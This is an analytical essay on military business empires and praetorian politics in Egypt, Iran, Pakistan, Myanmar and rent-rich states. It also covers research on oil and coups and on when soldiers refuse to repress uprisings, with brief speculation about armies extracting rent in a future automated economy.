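Popular estimates of the military's share of the Egyptian economy go as high as 40%. In December 2016 Sisi put it at only 1.5–2% of GDP, two months after saying it was no more than 1–1.5%. Enterprise's *Military accounts for 1.5-2% of GDP, says Sisi* (2016) mistakenly converted the 2% into $160–213 billion, the size of the whole economy. The Jerusalem Post's *Egypt's Sisi says military accounts for 1.5-2 percent of economy* gave the correct range of $2.4–4.3 billion.

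If the private sector produces about 75% of GDP, as Sayigh reports, the army cannot produce 40%. The remaining quarter has to include ministries, schools, public hospitals, the Suez Canal, state banks and hundreds of civilian state companies as well as the military. The 75% is an estimate, but it would have to be badly wrong for the army's share to reach 40%.

The army influences more of the economy than it produces. When a private contractor builds a road under military management, or a private tenant of Mustaqbal Misr grows wheat, the work counts as private production, even though the military decides who gets it and takes part of the money. Three quarters of GDP could be private while much of it depended on military permission.

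The published summary of *Owners of the Republic* (2019), Sayigh's earlier book-length report for the Carnegie Endowment, puts the military's share of the economy far below what most people believe. Sayigh argued that the formal military economy's net income could not exceed a few percentage points of GDP. A review in Middle East Quarterly called this unconvincing, because adding the army's many joint ventures would make its share several times larger. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since net income is what remains after costs, while a share in a joint venture's output includes money for wages and materials that the army never receives.

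Management fees give a rough idea of the scale of the military's income. Sisi said in October 2024 that the state had spent 10 trillion pounds, or $323 billion, on projects in his first ten years. If military agencies managed a quarter of that and kept between 5% and 35%, they received between $4 billion and $28 billion. That is $0.4–2.8 billion a year, or between 0.2% and 1.8% of 2016 GDP. Rent from land and the defence budget would add to this. But nobody knows whether the military managed a quarter of this total, and part of the fees must pay for real supervision.

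Even the number of companies is uncertain. The IMF's report mentions roughly 80 military companies, but the companies it lists under each parent body add up to 96. *Eye on Debt*, by the Cairo human rights group the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights, reads the same IMF report as counting 97. Sayigh writes that the number has more than doubled since 2013, yet the IMF found that only a quarter of the NSPO's 62 companies were less than about ten years old. The army may have bought older companies, or the lists may not match. The government's database of state companies left out the military ones. In November 2026 its new unit for state companies was still counting and classifying about 1,500 firms, according to Shorouk News' *خلال 10 أيام سيتم إطلاق البرنامج التنفيذي لوثيقة سياسة ملكية الدولة*.

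Researchers can measure the military's share of some markets, which reaches 36% at most and is highest in marble, cement and steel. They can also follow decrees and land transfers, but they cannot see the fees, the land agencies' accounts or who ends up with the money. By law, the state's audit agency receives the accounts of any company in which the state owns at least a quarter, but Sayigh reports that Sisi has exempted the military from the agency's oversight.

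### What the IMF asked for

Egypt has borrowed repeatedly from the IMF, so the fund has had more opportunity than most outsiders to press for change. The loan it approved in December 2022 was tied to a State Ownership Policy that Sisi had just endorsed, which lists the sectors the state will leave. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) pointed out that Egypt had made the IMF an unusual promise to make clear that the policy also covered military companies. Egypt also promised that these companies would disclose financial information.

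In February 2023 the government announced a list of companies for sale, which grew to 35. Two belonged to the army, the petrol station chain Wataniya and the water bottler Safi. By the end of 2024 the state had sold shares in nine of the 35, but not in either military company. It then promised to list both on the stock exchange in the first half of 2025, along with two more military companies, the petrol chain Chillout and the food producer Silo Foods. Later in 2025 a roads company joined them, and the deadline for some of the sales moved to 2026, according to The Media Line's *Egypt to sell stakes in military firms as part of IMF-backed reforms*.

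In March 2026 a source familiar with the loan said Egypt had to offer ten state companies, five of them military, and two state banks by the end of May (Ibrahim, 2026, *IMF ties $3.3 billion payout to Egypt asset sales by May*). By mid-year the government was again promising to offer ten companies, but only two of them belonged to the armed forces, the Egyptian news site Al Manassa (2026) reported. Sayigh counts only one share offering by a military company, a partial one in June 2026, after at least eight years of proposals.

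This is partly because many military companies lack the title deeds, consistent accounts or clear contracts that a stock exchange requires. Officers may also want to keep companies that bring in cash. Buyers have reason to hesitate too, because a company that depends on direct orders and tax exemptions may be worth little without them. If it keeps them after the sale, the economy is no more competitive than before.

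Other sales have gone better. The IMF wanted Egypt to raise about $1.5 billion from sales by the end of the programme and use all of it to reduce debt. Egypt had raised about $526 million by July, mostly from a wind farm, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gov’t pushes to close out its IMF program before December* (2026). In November it sold 45% of Banque du Caire, a civilian state bank, for $658 million, according to Africanews' *Egypt raises over $650 million in IPO of state-owned bank* (2026). None of the roughly $1.2 billion total came from selling a military company.

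The IMF kept paying Egypt, releasing about $1.8 billion in July 2026 although it said efforts to shrink the state's role had moved too slowly. The decision came days after Sisi ratified the law giving Mustaqbal Misr its new powers, according to The New Arab's *IMF unlocks about $1.8 billion for Egypt after reviews*. On 18 November IMF staff and the Egyptian government agreed on the final review, worth up to $2.3 billion more. The IMF welcomed the bank sale and said Egypt had committed to running state bodies, including Mustaqbal Misr, with oversight, transparency and fair competition. A week later the IMF's board had not yet voted, according to The Rio Times' *Egypt Awaits IMF Board Vote on US$2.3B* (2026). The programme expires on 15 December, and Sisi has indicated that Egypt will not ask for another.

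The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already argued that the IMF and other lenders had given up on serious structural reform in Egypt, and that the State Ownership Policy amounted to a case for more state ownership. The IMF is more positive and calls the updated policy for 2026–2030 "a significant upgrade" because it adds rules on how the state should manage what it keeps. Four years of promises to sell the military's petrol stations and bottled water business support the critics. These were probably among the easiest military assets to sell, and nobody proposed selling the land agencies.

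### What the system costs

Egypt's growth has recovered to 5.1% in the year to June 2026, and the army has built roads, power lines and housing quickly. Sayigh wrote in *Owners of the Republic* that "at best, the military makes good engineers, but bad economists." The main criticism is that the state has to borrow money for officers to build things few people need.

By mid-2024 Egypt had 49 new cities, most built under military management, with a total population of 1.7 million, or about 35,000 each. New Alamein, a fairly popular coastal resort, is only about 20% occupied in high season, and its desalination plant is underused. Families buy flats in such places to protect their savings from inflation and often leave them empty. The military earns its fees whether or not anyone lives there, so it has little reason to stop building. The government plans 38 "smart cities" for 32 million people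 by 2050.

The urban researcher Omnia Khalil estimates that projects in Greater Cairo had displaced between 1.7 and 2.8 million residents by 2024. There is not enough replacement housing, and it is often far from their work.

Debt payments will take 64% of state spending in the 2026–27 budget. The government has to raise about 40% of GDP a year to cover its deficit and repay maturing loans, according to Arab News' *IMF reaches $2.3bn staff-level agreement with Egypt on final loan reviews*. Military projects added to the borrowing, which the civilian government is responsible for repaying. The pandemic, the war in Ukraine, attacks on Red Sea shipping and this year's war in Iran also hurt Egypt.

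Private firms also have trouble borrowing. Public investment made up 74% of all investment in 2022–23, and by March 2024 loans to private borrowers were only about a tenth of the assets of Egypt's two largest banks. Most of this money goes to the government in general, not to the army. The military's own effect is harder to measure because it includes businesses that are never started. The IMF notes that investors may avoid a market where they would have to compete with the armed forces, even if the military's share of it is small.

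### What would carry over to an automated economy

Egypt's officers could profit from the private economy without running it. Factories with no workers would still need land, electricity, water and imported chips, and an army that controlled the permits for these could charge the owners much as Egypt's army charges hotels and farmers. It could do so without understanding the machines or risking a coup.

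Owners could also find it harder to resist this kind of pressure than an open seizure. The threat of a remote shutdown might deter soldiers from storming a factory, but an owner would be unlikely to shut one down over a licence fee. Soldiers can raise fees slowly and tell each owner that the others have already paid.

The army needed a head of state, though, because the highway designations, the food monopoly and the tax exemptions all came from a president or a government that gave military claims the force of law. In an automated economy the ruler might prefer to side with the owners, especially if they paid more tax than the soldiers could extract. Or the ruler might set one agency against another, as Sisi has done. Branches that compete for favour are less able to act together, which a praetorian class must be able to do.

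The comparison with an automated economy fails partly because Egypt still needs its workers. A fifth of Egyptians work in farming, and about 67% of jobs are informal. If the army takes too much, contractors go bankrupt, farmers leave the land and food becomes more expensive, which is dangerous for any Egyptian government. Machines would keep producing even if an army took too much, though their owners could still build the next factory abroad.

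Egypt also depends partly on foreign money. It received about $200 billion in loans, grants and politically motivated investment between 2013 and 2024, then another $87 billion in investments, write-offs and aid, some of it only pledged, in 2024 and 2025. Foreign lenders have obtained few concessions from the army, but their money pays for many of the projects it profits from, and much of the construction would stop without it. An army in a rich automated economy could instead depend on what the country's own machines produced.

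Debt also makes Egypt less attractive to seize. In 2023–24 interest payments took 9.8% of GDP and 78% of government revenue, so the state collected only about 12.5% of GDP. If soldiers in the earlier example could take 12.5% of output instead of 40%, keeping them loyal when a coup has a 30% chance of success would cost about 4% of output instead of about 12%. The treasury of an automated economy could be worth several times as much to whoever held it.

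## Armies in other economies that live on rent

Egypt's officers share the country's income with a president who can still move it from one agency to another. Armies in Pakistan, Myanmar and Iran have also built business empires, and in Iran the soldiers may now have more power than the ruler. But Saudi Arabia, Botswana and Norway have armies and plenty of resource income without a praetorian class.

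### Pakistan's foundations and housing estates

Pakistan has little oil, so its army had to create most of its own rent. In 1954 the armed forces took money set aside for Second World War veterans and invested it in industry, starting with a textile mill. This became the Fauji Foundation, which now makes fertiliser, cement, food and electricity. The army, air force and navy each added its own foundation between 1971 and 1982. The foundations are formally welfare bodies and run hospitals, schools and training for former soldiers and their families.

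Officers gain more from urban land. Defence Housing Authorities take over land on the edges of the large cities, build roads and sewers, and divide it into plots. Officers can buy these plots well below the market price and resell them. A general may acquire several plots over a career, while an ordinary soldier usually gets a pension, hospital care and perhaps a job in a foundation's factory.

Ayesha Siddiqa, a Pakistani political scientist, estimated in 2007 that the private businesses of Pakistan's military owned assets worth about $20 billion. If those assets earned 10% a year, the annual profit would have been about $2 billion, a little over 1% of Pakistan's GDP at the time. Land would add to this, since Siddiqa also estimated that the armed forces controlled about 12% of state land.

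The first foundation was set up four years before Pakistan's first successful coup, but most of the growth came later. Acemoglu and colleagues list three generals who ruled the country: Ayub Khan, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq and Pervez Musharraf. Elected governments have held office since 2008 and have left the foundations and housing authorities largely alone. Officers can therefore keep their income without holding the top office, as long as civilians think taking it away is too dangerous.

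### Myanmar's two conglomerates

Myanmar's army took political power decades before it set up its conglomerates. It seized the government in 1962 and ran a socialist economy for a quarter of a century. After it crushed an uprising in 1988, a new junta opened the country to trade and founded two conglomerates to profit from it, Myanma Economic Holdings in 1990 and the Myanmar Economic Corporation in 1997.

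In 2019 a fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council reported that the Myanmar army's two conglomerates owned at least 120 businesses, from banking and insurance to construction and tourism. They and their subsidiaries also held licences to mine jade and rubies. The mission concluded that this income helped the army escape civilian oversight, and it urged foreign companies to cut their ties. It did not estimate the army's share of the economy, which is hard to judge from the number of companies because they can be small, as Egypt's hundred or so military firms are.

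Holdings' shareholders were serving and retired soldiers and military units. Amnesty International obtained some of Holdings' records and reported in 2020 that the company had paid its shareholders about 107 billion kyat between 1990 and 2011, most of it to the units. Amnesty valued this at $18 billion, using the official exchange rate of about six kyat to the dollar. The street rate was around a thousand kyat to the dollar by the late 2000s, so the real value was much smaller.

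Myanmar's army let a partly elected government take office in 2011, under a constitution that reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for soldiers and gave the army control of defence, the police and the borders. Although the army still had these guarantees and its own companies, it seized power again in February 2021, after its party badly lost an election.

### How Iran's Guards became rich

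Iran's new rulers created the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps in 1979 to protect the revolution, alongside a regular army they distrusted. During the 1980–1988 war with Iraq, the Guards had no administration of their own to move fuel and equipment to the front. The Government of Canada's *The resistance economy* describes how they built a separate supply network, which had become a self-sufficient industrial system by the end of the war.

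President Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani then invited the Revolutionary Guards to help rebuild the country. Valadbaygi (2025), in *Beyond the IRGC*, explains this as part of a pact. Rafsanjani needed the support of the Guards and the *bonyads* to weaken left-wing Islamists who opposed his market reforms. The bonyads are religious foundations that had received much of the property confiscated from the old elite, and Rafsanjani spared them from privatisation. Jalilvand (2026), in *The wartime economic takeover of the Iranian state*, adds that Rafsanjani also hoped to steer the commanders away from politics. The Guards' engineering arm, Khatam al-Anbiya, grew out of this arrangement.

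The Guards made much larger gains after 2006, when the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, allowed "public, non-governmental" bodies to own up to 80% of the shares in major state industries, including banks, energy and telecommunications. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a former commander, used the decree to transfer state companies to the Guards and the bonyads. Sanctions also helped the Guards. When Shell and Total left Iran's giant South Pars gas field, subsidiaries of Khatam al-Anbiya received the work without competing for it. By 2017 Khatam al-Anbiya had completed more than 2,500 projects.

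Two presidents tried to reverse the process. Mohammad Khatami's government listed more than 1,000 bonyad companies for privatisation, but the Guardian Council, which can veto laws, blocked the plan. Hassan Rouhani complained that assets had passed from "an unarmed government" to "a government with arms", but he could not reverse the transfer even while sanctions were lifted after 2015.

Estimates of the Guards' share of the economy are high and unreliable. DW's *Iran* (2020) reported that most experts put it at a third or more, counting the religious foundations known as bonyads. Valadbaygi calculates that the Guards, the rest of the military and the bonyads together accounted for more than half of GDP in 2013. The Guards' own share must be lower, because the bonyads answer to the supreme leader and much of their wealth is outside the Guards' control. Jalilvand gives no percentage because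 the data are too poor.

It is also hard to tell how the Guards divide the money by rank. They publish no accounts, according to Ynetnews' *US sanctions relief could hand Iran’s Guards a postwar business jackpot*. They have cooperative and welfare funds for their members, and the Basij, their volunteer militia, has an investment fund with stakes in oil, banking and industry. Jalilvand expects people at the top of politics and business to gain most, while private firms do much of the work as subcontractors for little of the profit. Egypt's contractors are in a similar position.

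### Who rules Iran after the 2026 war

US and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026. The Guards helped install his son Mojtaba as supreme leader, Ynetnews reports, and the war has made the Guards more important to the state's finances.

Sanctions and a US blockade have made legal trade difficult, and the Guards run the smuggling networks that still bring in foreign currency. The war has also damaged factories and reduced tax revenue. Jalilvand concludes that the state now relies on revenue the Guards collect, "rather than the other way around". In May Iran set up an authority to charge ships for passing through the Strait of Hormuz, which the Guards effectively control. The highest estimates of the possible revenue are several dozen billion dollars a year. But Mohsen Rezaei, a former Guards commander who now runs the Supreme National Security Council, told CNN on 30 November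 that the strait would stay closed until Washington accepted Iran's terms, and Iran cannot collect tolls while it is closed.

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said on 5 December that the Guards were "calling the shots" and suggested they could remove Mojtaba Khamenei. Gulf News' *‘They are calling the shots’* notes that Ratcliffe gave no evidence, that only an assembly of clerics can legally dismiss the leader, and that there is no public sign of the Guards preparing to try. Reinhard Schulze, a scholar of Islam whose analysis appears in Digi24's *Cine conduce cu adevărat Iranul?*, believes six men take the main decisions, including the heads of the judiciary and parliament. He describes them as a cartel of groups with partly different interests, not a classic junta.

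In *Tehran Games*, Azizi (2026) disagrees with Ratcliffe and argues that Mojtaba Khamenei is consolidating power. Khamenei chose Rezaei for the security council in August, and Rezaei's rise reflects the success of hardliners who are closer to the new leader. Both readings fit the facts, because nobody outside a small circle has seen or heard Khamenei since the strike that injured him, and appointments come in writing, so outsiders cannot tell who decides them.

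The Guards fit the definition of a praetorian class better than Egypt's officers do, because they helped choose the ruler and take a large share of national income. They had already been wealthy for some twenty years, so in Iran wealth did come before control of the top office. But the war gave them the chance to take that control. It killed the leader and senior politicians such as Ali Larijani, and it left everyone else dependent on the Guards for defence and cash. Rafsanjani's idea of keeping commanders busy with business worked for a while, but it also made them much stronger when the crisis came.

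### Rich states without a praetorian class

The Saudi royal family had united its kingdom by 1932, six years before drillers found oil there in large quantities. The oil money went to the king, and princes have held most of the senior commands ever since. A Saudi officer lives on wages and contracts that the family controls. Other Gulf monarchies have similar arrangements, and several host US bases, so they can survive with smaller armies than their wealth might otherwise require. Kuwait still exists because a US-led coalition drove out Iraq's army in 1991.

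These rulers also spend on the public. In February and March 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced more than $100 billion of new spending. The greatest danger to Gulf rulers has often come from relatives. The emir of Qatar lost his throne to a cousin in 1972, and the cousin lost it to his own son in 1995.

Botswana became independent in 1966 without an army. Prospectors found its first big diamond mine the next year, and the state took half of the company that ran it. By the time Botswana founded a defence force in 1977, after raids from neighbouring Rhodesia, an elected government was already receiving and budgeting the diamond money. Senior officers have since gone into politics. One former commander, Ian Khama, became president in 2008 after leaving the army and joining the ruling party.

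Norway had a constitution, a parliament and a tax office long before it struck oil in 1969. It has put its surplus oil revenue in a public fund since the 1990s, and parliament decides how much to spend. Norwegian soldiers are mostly conscripts who go back to civilian jobs. They would have little chance of running the country for their own profit, and the public would not accept it.

### What the statistics show about oil and coups

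In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013) followed dictatorships in 114 countries from 1947 to 2007. They counted transitions to democracy, which happened in about 2.2% of years, separately from transitions to another dictatorship, which happened in about 2.4%. They compared each country's record in years of higher oil income with its record in years of lower oil income.

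More oil made a new dictatorship less likely and had no clear effect on the chance of democracy. In the simplest model, a very large rise in oil income (two standard deviations) goes with a fall of 4 percentage points in the yearly risk of a new dictatorship. That fall is impossibly large, since the average risk is only 2.4%, and it comes from fitting a straight line to rare events. On the same estimate, a more typical swing within one country would lower the risk by about 0.8 points, or a third. Without the Middle East and North Africa, where oil income varies most, the result is a little weaker and no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

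Wright and colleagues also find that oil income raises military spending in dictatorships, and infer that rulers use the money to buy soldiers' loyalty. Their 2014 Good Authority article for general readers, *How oil helps dictatorships survive*, contrasts Thailand, with twelve coups since 1932, and oil-producing Malaysia, with none. The inference is plausible but indirect, because regimes can fall to rebels or revolutions as well as to their own officers, and higher spending could go on tanks without making anyone more loyal.

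Brausmann and Grieg (2023) studied discoveries of giant oil and gas fields, which are a better test because rulers cannot easily time them. Large finds reduced an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30–50% and more than doubled expected time in office.

Langø, Bell and Wolford (2022) show that coup attempts are unusually likely between a discovery and the first revenue, when plotters can see the prize but the ruler cannot yet afford to protect it. These attempts usually fail. Once the money flows, the ruler's greater ability to pay for protection roughly offsets the greater prize. A ruler can therefore survive longer on average after a discovery and still face more plots at the start. Lee reports a similar explanation for civil wars from the political scientist Jeff Colgan, who argues that oil brings more conflict at home but that rebels seldom win because governments usually have more oil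 money.

Automation could open the same kind of gap. Soldiers would know that machines were about to produce enormous wealth while the machines' owners still had little of it to spend. On this evidence, the years just before full automation could be more dangerous for the owners than the years after it.

Where the oil lies also seems to matter. *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?* (2019) finds that sudden changes in the oil price promote coups in countries that pump mainly on land and prevent them in countries that pump mainly at sea, probably because rulers build up armies to guard oil on land, and a large army can turn on the ruler. The working-paper version, *Does oil promote or prevent coups?* (2014), covers 172 countries from 1900 to 2012. *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation* (Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei, 2022) finds that in 132 countries between 1962 and 2009, windfalls worsened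 armed conflict where oil was on land and eased it where oil was at sea.

Factories and data centres are mostly on land, where soldiers can guard or seize them. Outsiders can also attack them. In the same CNN interview, Rezaei named the data centres being built in the Gulf among the places Iran could attack if the war resumed. Owners who responded by hiring more guards would face the same risk as a ruler with oil on land, that the guards could seize what they protect. But Saudi Arabia pumps most of its oil on land and has never had a successful military coup, so location matters less than who commands the guards.

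### How well the model fits

Acemoglu and colleagues' model leaves open how resource income affects what an elite already in power does, and the studies of dictatorships suggest that such elites usually pay for loyalty. The model also predicts that resource income makes coups against new democracies more likely. Wright and colleagues studied only dictatorships, so they cannot test this prediction.

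Soldiers' distrust of a new democracy is an example of a *commitment problem*, in which people don't believe a promise because they can see that whoever made it will gain by breaking it later. The government would therefore have to pay soldiers in one year for everything they could gain from a coup over many years. In the earlier example, where machines do the work, guards are 1% of the population and a coup has a 30% chance of success, this would cost more than five times the country's yearly output. The government could afford to prevent a coup only if the coup's chance of success were below about 5%.

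Resource income hardly matters in that example. When people do the work and soldiers can tax only 40% of output, the limit is still about 5%, because the prize and the money available to protect it grow together. Resource wealth matters more when the army is so large that each soldier's share of the spoils is not much better than civilian life.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite Nigeria, where the army overthrew an elected government in 1983, as a case of oil money undermining democracy. But Nigeria's oil revenue had been falling for three years, so the coup is an equally good example of a government running out of money. They also name Benin, Madagascar and Mali as resource-poor countries where democracy had done better. Mali's army has since seized power, in 2012 and 2020, and soldiers took over Madagascar in 2025. Myanmar's 2021 coup fits the prediction better, because the army was rich and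 had no reason to trust the young elected government.

In an extension of the model that adds a foreign threat, democracy is safer when the army matters more for defence. A government that needs its soldiers against an invader will not disband them, so they can believe its promises. The case of Botswana, which created its army because of raids across its border, is consistent with this.

### What separates the two groups

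In Norway, Botswana and Saudi Arabia, a parliament or a royal family controlled the money before the army was strong enough to claim it, and it mattered little which. Pakistan's army was stronger than the civilian parties from independence, and Myanmar's army was already in power when it founded its companies.

The form of payment also affects how much control a ruler has over soldiers. Saudi officers depend on a budget that the royal family can cut. Soldiers in Pakistan, Myanmar and Iran have companies and land that bring in money whether or not the ruler is pleased with them, and Iran's presidents Khatami and Rouhani found such assets hard to take back. Iran's experience suggests that the owners of an automated economy should pay their guards in wages rather than shares, even though shares would give the guards a reason to protect the machines.

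A crisis can change the balance between rulers and their armed forces. War and sanctions left Iran's rulers with only their own forces to rely on, whereas the small Gulf states could call on the United States. Saudi Arabia also keeps a national guard separate from its army, so neither can easily act alone.

All of these countries still depend on human work. Oil needs few workers, but Norway taxes an economy in which most adults have jobs, and Botswana's mines, farms and offices all need staff. The Gulf monarchies are perhaps the closest match to an automated economy, because many of their citizens have comfortable state jobs that the economy could manage without. But foreigners, who make up nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates, do most of the necessary work there. Basic services would fail if they left, so a Gulf army that took over would have to persuade them to stay.

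## When soldiers refuse to put down an uprising

Rulers who give soldiers land, companies or high wages expect obedience in return. The hardest order to obey is usually the order to fire on fellow citizens, and armies have often refused it. Leon Trotsky, who helped lead the Russian revolution of 1917, thought a break in the army's mood decides the fate of every revolution. Political scientists have since used surveys of soldiers and records of several hundred uprisings to work out when this happens.

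### Five answers to an order

Soldiers ordered to clear a square can obey, or they can shirk by staying in the ranks but doing the job slowly, badly or not at all. For example, a truck will not start, a company arrives after dark, or riflemen fire over people's heads. Some soldiers desert and go home, and others join the opposition and bring their weapons. Officers who command enough troops can remove the ruler in a coup.

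The danger of each choice depends on who wins. Obeying is safest if the ruler survives, but soldiers who obeyed may be tried if the ruler falls. Shirking is fairly safe either way, because commanders cannot easily tell it from incompetence and a new government has little to punish. Deserters need somewhere to hide. Soldiers who change sides or join a coup risk execution if they lose, but they can expect the largest rewards if they win.

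Pay encourages obedience only while soldiers expect to keep receiving it. Nepstad (2013), in *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, lists ten things that make mutiny easier or harder and argues that two matter most. These are whether troops get economic or political benefits from the regime and whether they think it is fragile, which they judge from how foreign governments react.

The risk of punishment depends on what other soldiers do. A court martial can jail one rifleman who refuses to fire, but no ruler can jail a whole division during an uprising. Soldiers and their commanders therefore each try to guess what the rest will do. Apolte (2022), in *Mass Protests, Security-Elite Defection, and Revolution*, argues that mass protests can lead commanders to settle on the same passive response. Many regimes have collapsed under protest without a coup, and in the cases Apolte examines,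 the commanders had already given up on the ruler without acting against him. Passivity is easier to coordinate than a coup because nobody has to move first.

According to Neu (2018), the military is also more likely to defect when more people take part in a campaign. A Peace Science Digest summary of the research describes soldiers as "bandwagoning" with an uprising they expect to win. It adds that defection is more common when rulers split up their forces to prevent coups.

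### What Algerian soldiers said

Researchers can rarely ask soldiers about putting down an uprising while one is under way. The political scientist Sharan Grewal did so in Algeria, where officers have long profited from oil money and other, often illicit, businesses. The Algerian army killed hundreds of people when it put down riots in 1988. In 1992 it cancelled an election that Islamists were about to win, and more than 200,000 people died in the civil war that followed.

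In February 2019 huge crowds began to march every Friday against Algeria's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, who was almost fully paralysed after a stroke. The army chief called for Bouteflika's removal in March and again on 2 April, and Bouteflika resigned two hours after the second call. The marches went on for almost another year, increasingly against the generals. Soldiers never fired on them, and only one protester died.

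*Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* (Grewal 2023) examines why an army with so much to lose held back. From April 2019 to February 2020, Grewal placed advertisements on Facebook inviting Algerians to take a survey about politics. Almost 4,000 people who completed it reported military experience. Grewal dropped those who did not know that a sergeant outranks a corporal and those who gave implausible answers, such as conscripts who claimed to be officers, leaving 2,235.

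Grewal's main question was whether "the military" would agree to repress the protesters if ordered to. Respondents were not asked what they would do themselves, partly because few would admit it and partly because soldiers act on what they expect each other to do. About 73% said the military would refuse, and 10.5% said it would agree.

Before asking this question, Grewal showed some respondents a short, randomly chosen reminder. One group read the protesters' chant that the army and the people are brothers. Conscripts who read it were about 10 percentage points more likely to expect restraint, but volunteers were about 8 points less likely. Grewal suggests that the chant reminded conscripts of how much they had in common with the crowd and volunteers of how they differed from it. Another group read that the opposition wanted democratic control of the armed forces. Officers who read this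 expected more repression, but ordinary soldiers, who gain little from the army's privileges, did not. Expectations of restraint were about 7 points lower among respondents reminded that Russia, Algeria's main arms supplier, backed the government. A reminder that the United Nations supported the protests had no effect.

Respondents who saw the protests as completely nonviolent were also about 10 points more likely to expect restraint. Among senior officers the gap was about 35 points, but the sample included only 70 of them, and officers who already disliked the protesters may have been quicker to see violence. The findings on the reminders are more reliable because Grewal assigned the reminders at random. Still, the sample leaves out soldiers without internet access, and two thirds of the respondents had already left the forces.

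The army showed some restraint, but it ignored the protesters' demands and held elections on its own timetable, while the police arrested hundreds of people. Brookings' *Algeria's Uprising* (2019) drew on an online survey of more than 9,000 Algerians, including 1,700 military personnel. It reported that soldiers and junior officers largely agreed with the protesters about corruption and democracy, but predicted that personnel of all ranks would clash with the protesters over the military's political and economic privileges.

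Protesters also try to predict how soldiers will behave. In *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, Matthew Cebul and Grewal found that Algerian civilians expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest when reminded that most of their army consists of conscripts.

### Why a competent army may let its ruler fall

The guardianship dilemma usually concerns coups. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army can also betray a ruler by failing to fight off an uprising, and argues that dictators with a competent army have more reason to fear this than a coup. A competent army is useful to whoever governs next, so it often survives a change of regime intact and therefore has little reason to take risks for the current ruler.

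A simple calculation, with illustrative numbers that do not come from Paine, shows how this works. Suppose an army values life under its present ruler at 100. Firing on the crowd would save the ruler four times in five, and the army gets nothing if it fires and loses, so obeying is worth 80. If the army stands aside, it has a 90% chance of surviving the change, and a moderate new government would treat it almost as well, at 95. Standing aside is worth about 86, so the army lets the ruler fall.

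If the opposition were a revolutionary movement that meant to destroy the old army, the army's chance of surviving might be 10%. Standing aside would then be worth less than 10, and the army would fight. Paine concludes that only radical movements that threaten everyone at the top of a regime can make a competent army loyal. Rulers therefore have good reason to choose a competent army only in that case. Otherwise, they may be better off with less competent soldiers who have no future without them.

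McMahon and Slantchev's case that serious threats keep armies loyal is weaker in an uprising, because the ruler's enemies need not be the army's. Egypt's army held back in 2011, when crowds wanted President Hosni Mubarak gone and chanted that the army and the people were one hand. In 2013 it killed hundreds of supporters of the ousted Mohamed Morsi, and Grewal attributes that repression partly to threats to the military's interests.

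### What the records of past uprisings show

Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compiled the best-known data on uprisings, Nonviolent and Violent Conflict Outcomes (NAVCO). The first version covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or secede. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) reports that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns achieved their goals, against 26% of the violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. Such defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones.

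Chenoweth and Stephan also report that defections made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed. This figure is easy to misread because it compares the odds of success against failure, not the success rates, and it comes from a statistical model of only 94 campaigns. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns had no large defection, so at least 35% of campaigns without one succeeded, and a defection could not have raised the success rate more than about threefold. Grewal cites a more modest figure from their later book, where large defections make success 60% more likely. Combined with the article's figures, this would mean that about 43% of nonviolent campaigns succeed without a large defection and 68% with one.

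Defection had no statistically significant effect on whether violent campaigns succeeded. Stephan and Chenoweth warn that their design cannot establish cause, because it does not track the order of events. A correlation between defection and success would also appear if soldiers abandoned rulers who were already losing. The data also miss movements that the state crushed before anyone noticed them, which makes resistance look more successful than it is.

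*Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) extended the data to 389 campaigns between 1945 and 2013, including the Arab uprisings. Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2001, and small amounts of violence by protesters have become more common in them. Grewal's results suggest a possible link between these trends, since violence by protesters gives senior officers an argument for shooting.

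Researchers have disagreed about whether nonviolence causes defection. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, wrote that nonviolent tactics are much more likely to lead to defection than violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth had found no significant difference. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, explain the mixed evidence by separating kinds of disloyalty that earlier work had grouped together. Nonviolent campaigns make shirking, public criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support for it more likely. Desertion and changing sides are more likely during violent campaigns.

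They trace the difference to what soldiers face in each kind of campaign. Soldiers find it harder to live with shooting unarmed people, but an unarmed crowd does not threaten their lives, so staying in uniform and doing little is attractive. Armed rebels may kill soldiers who stay, and defectors can join the rebels' force.

*Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a dataset that others can use to test these distinctions. Like the updated NAVCO data, it ends in 2013, so neither includes the uprisings of the 2020s.

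In *A long walk to freedom*, a master's thesis on 250 campaigns between 1945 and 2006, Williamson (2018) finds that nonviolent campaigns become less likely to succeed the longer they last, because crowds shrink and defections become rarer. All the successful unarmed campaigns of the Arab Spring took less than a year. Violent campaigns win at a slow but fairly steady rate.

### Five uprisings since 2024

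In Bangladesh, students began protesting in July 2024 against a quota that reserved government jobs for the families of veterans. Police, paramilitaries and armed supporters of Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina attacked them, and the UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people died that summer. On the evening of 4 August the army chief, a relative of Hasina's by marriage, agreed with the other generals that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Hasina fled to India the next day.

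The Bangladeshi army had money at stake as well as its reputation, because its soldiers earn much more on UN peacekeeping missions than at home. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, later said that the UN had warned the army it might lose this work if it joined the crackdown. The army denied receiving any such warning directly. If Türk is right, the UN mattered in Bangladesh because the army depended on it for peacekeeping income, just as Russia mattered more than the UN to Algerian soldiers because they depended on Russian weapons.

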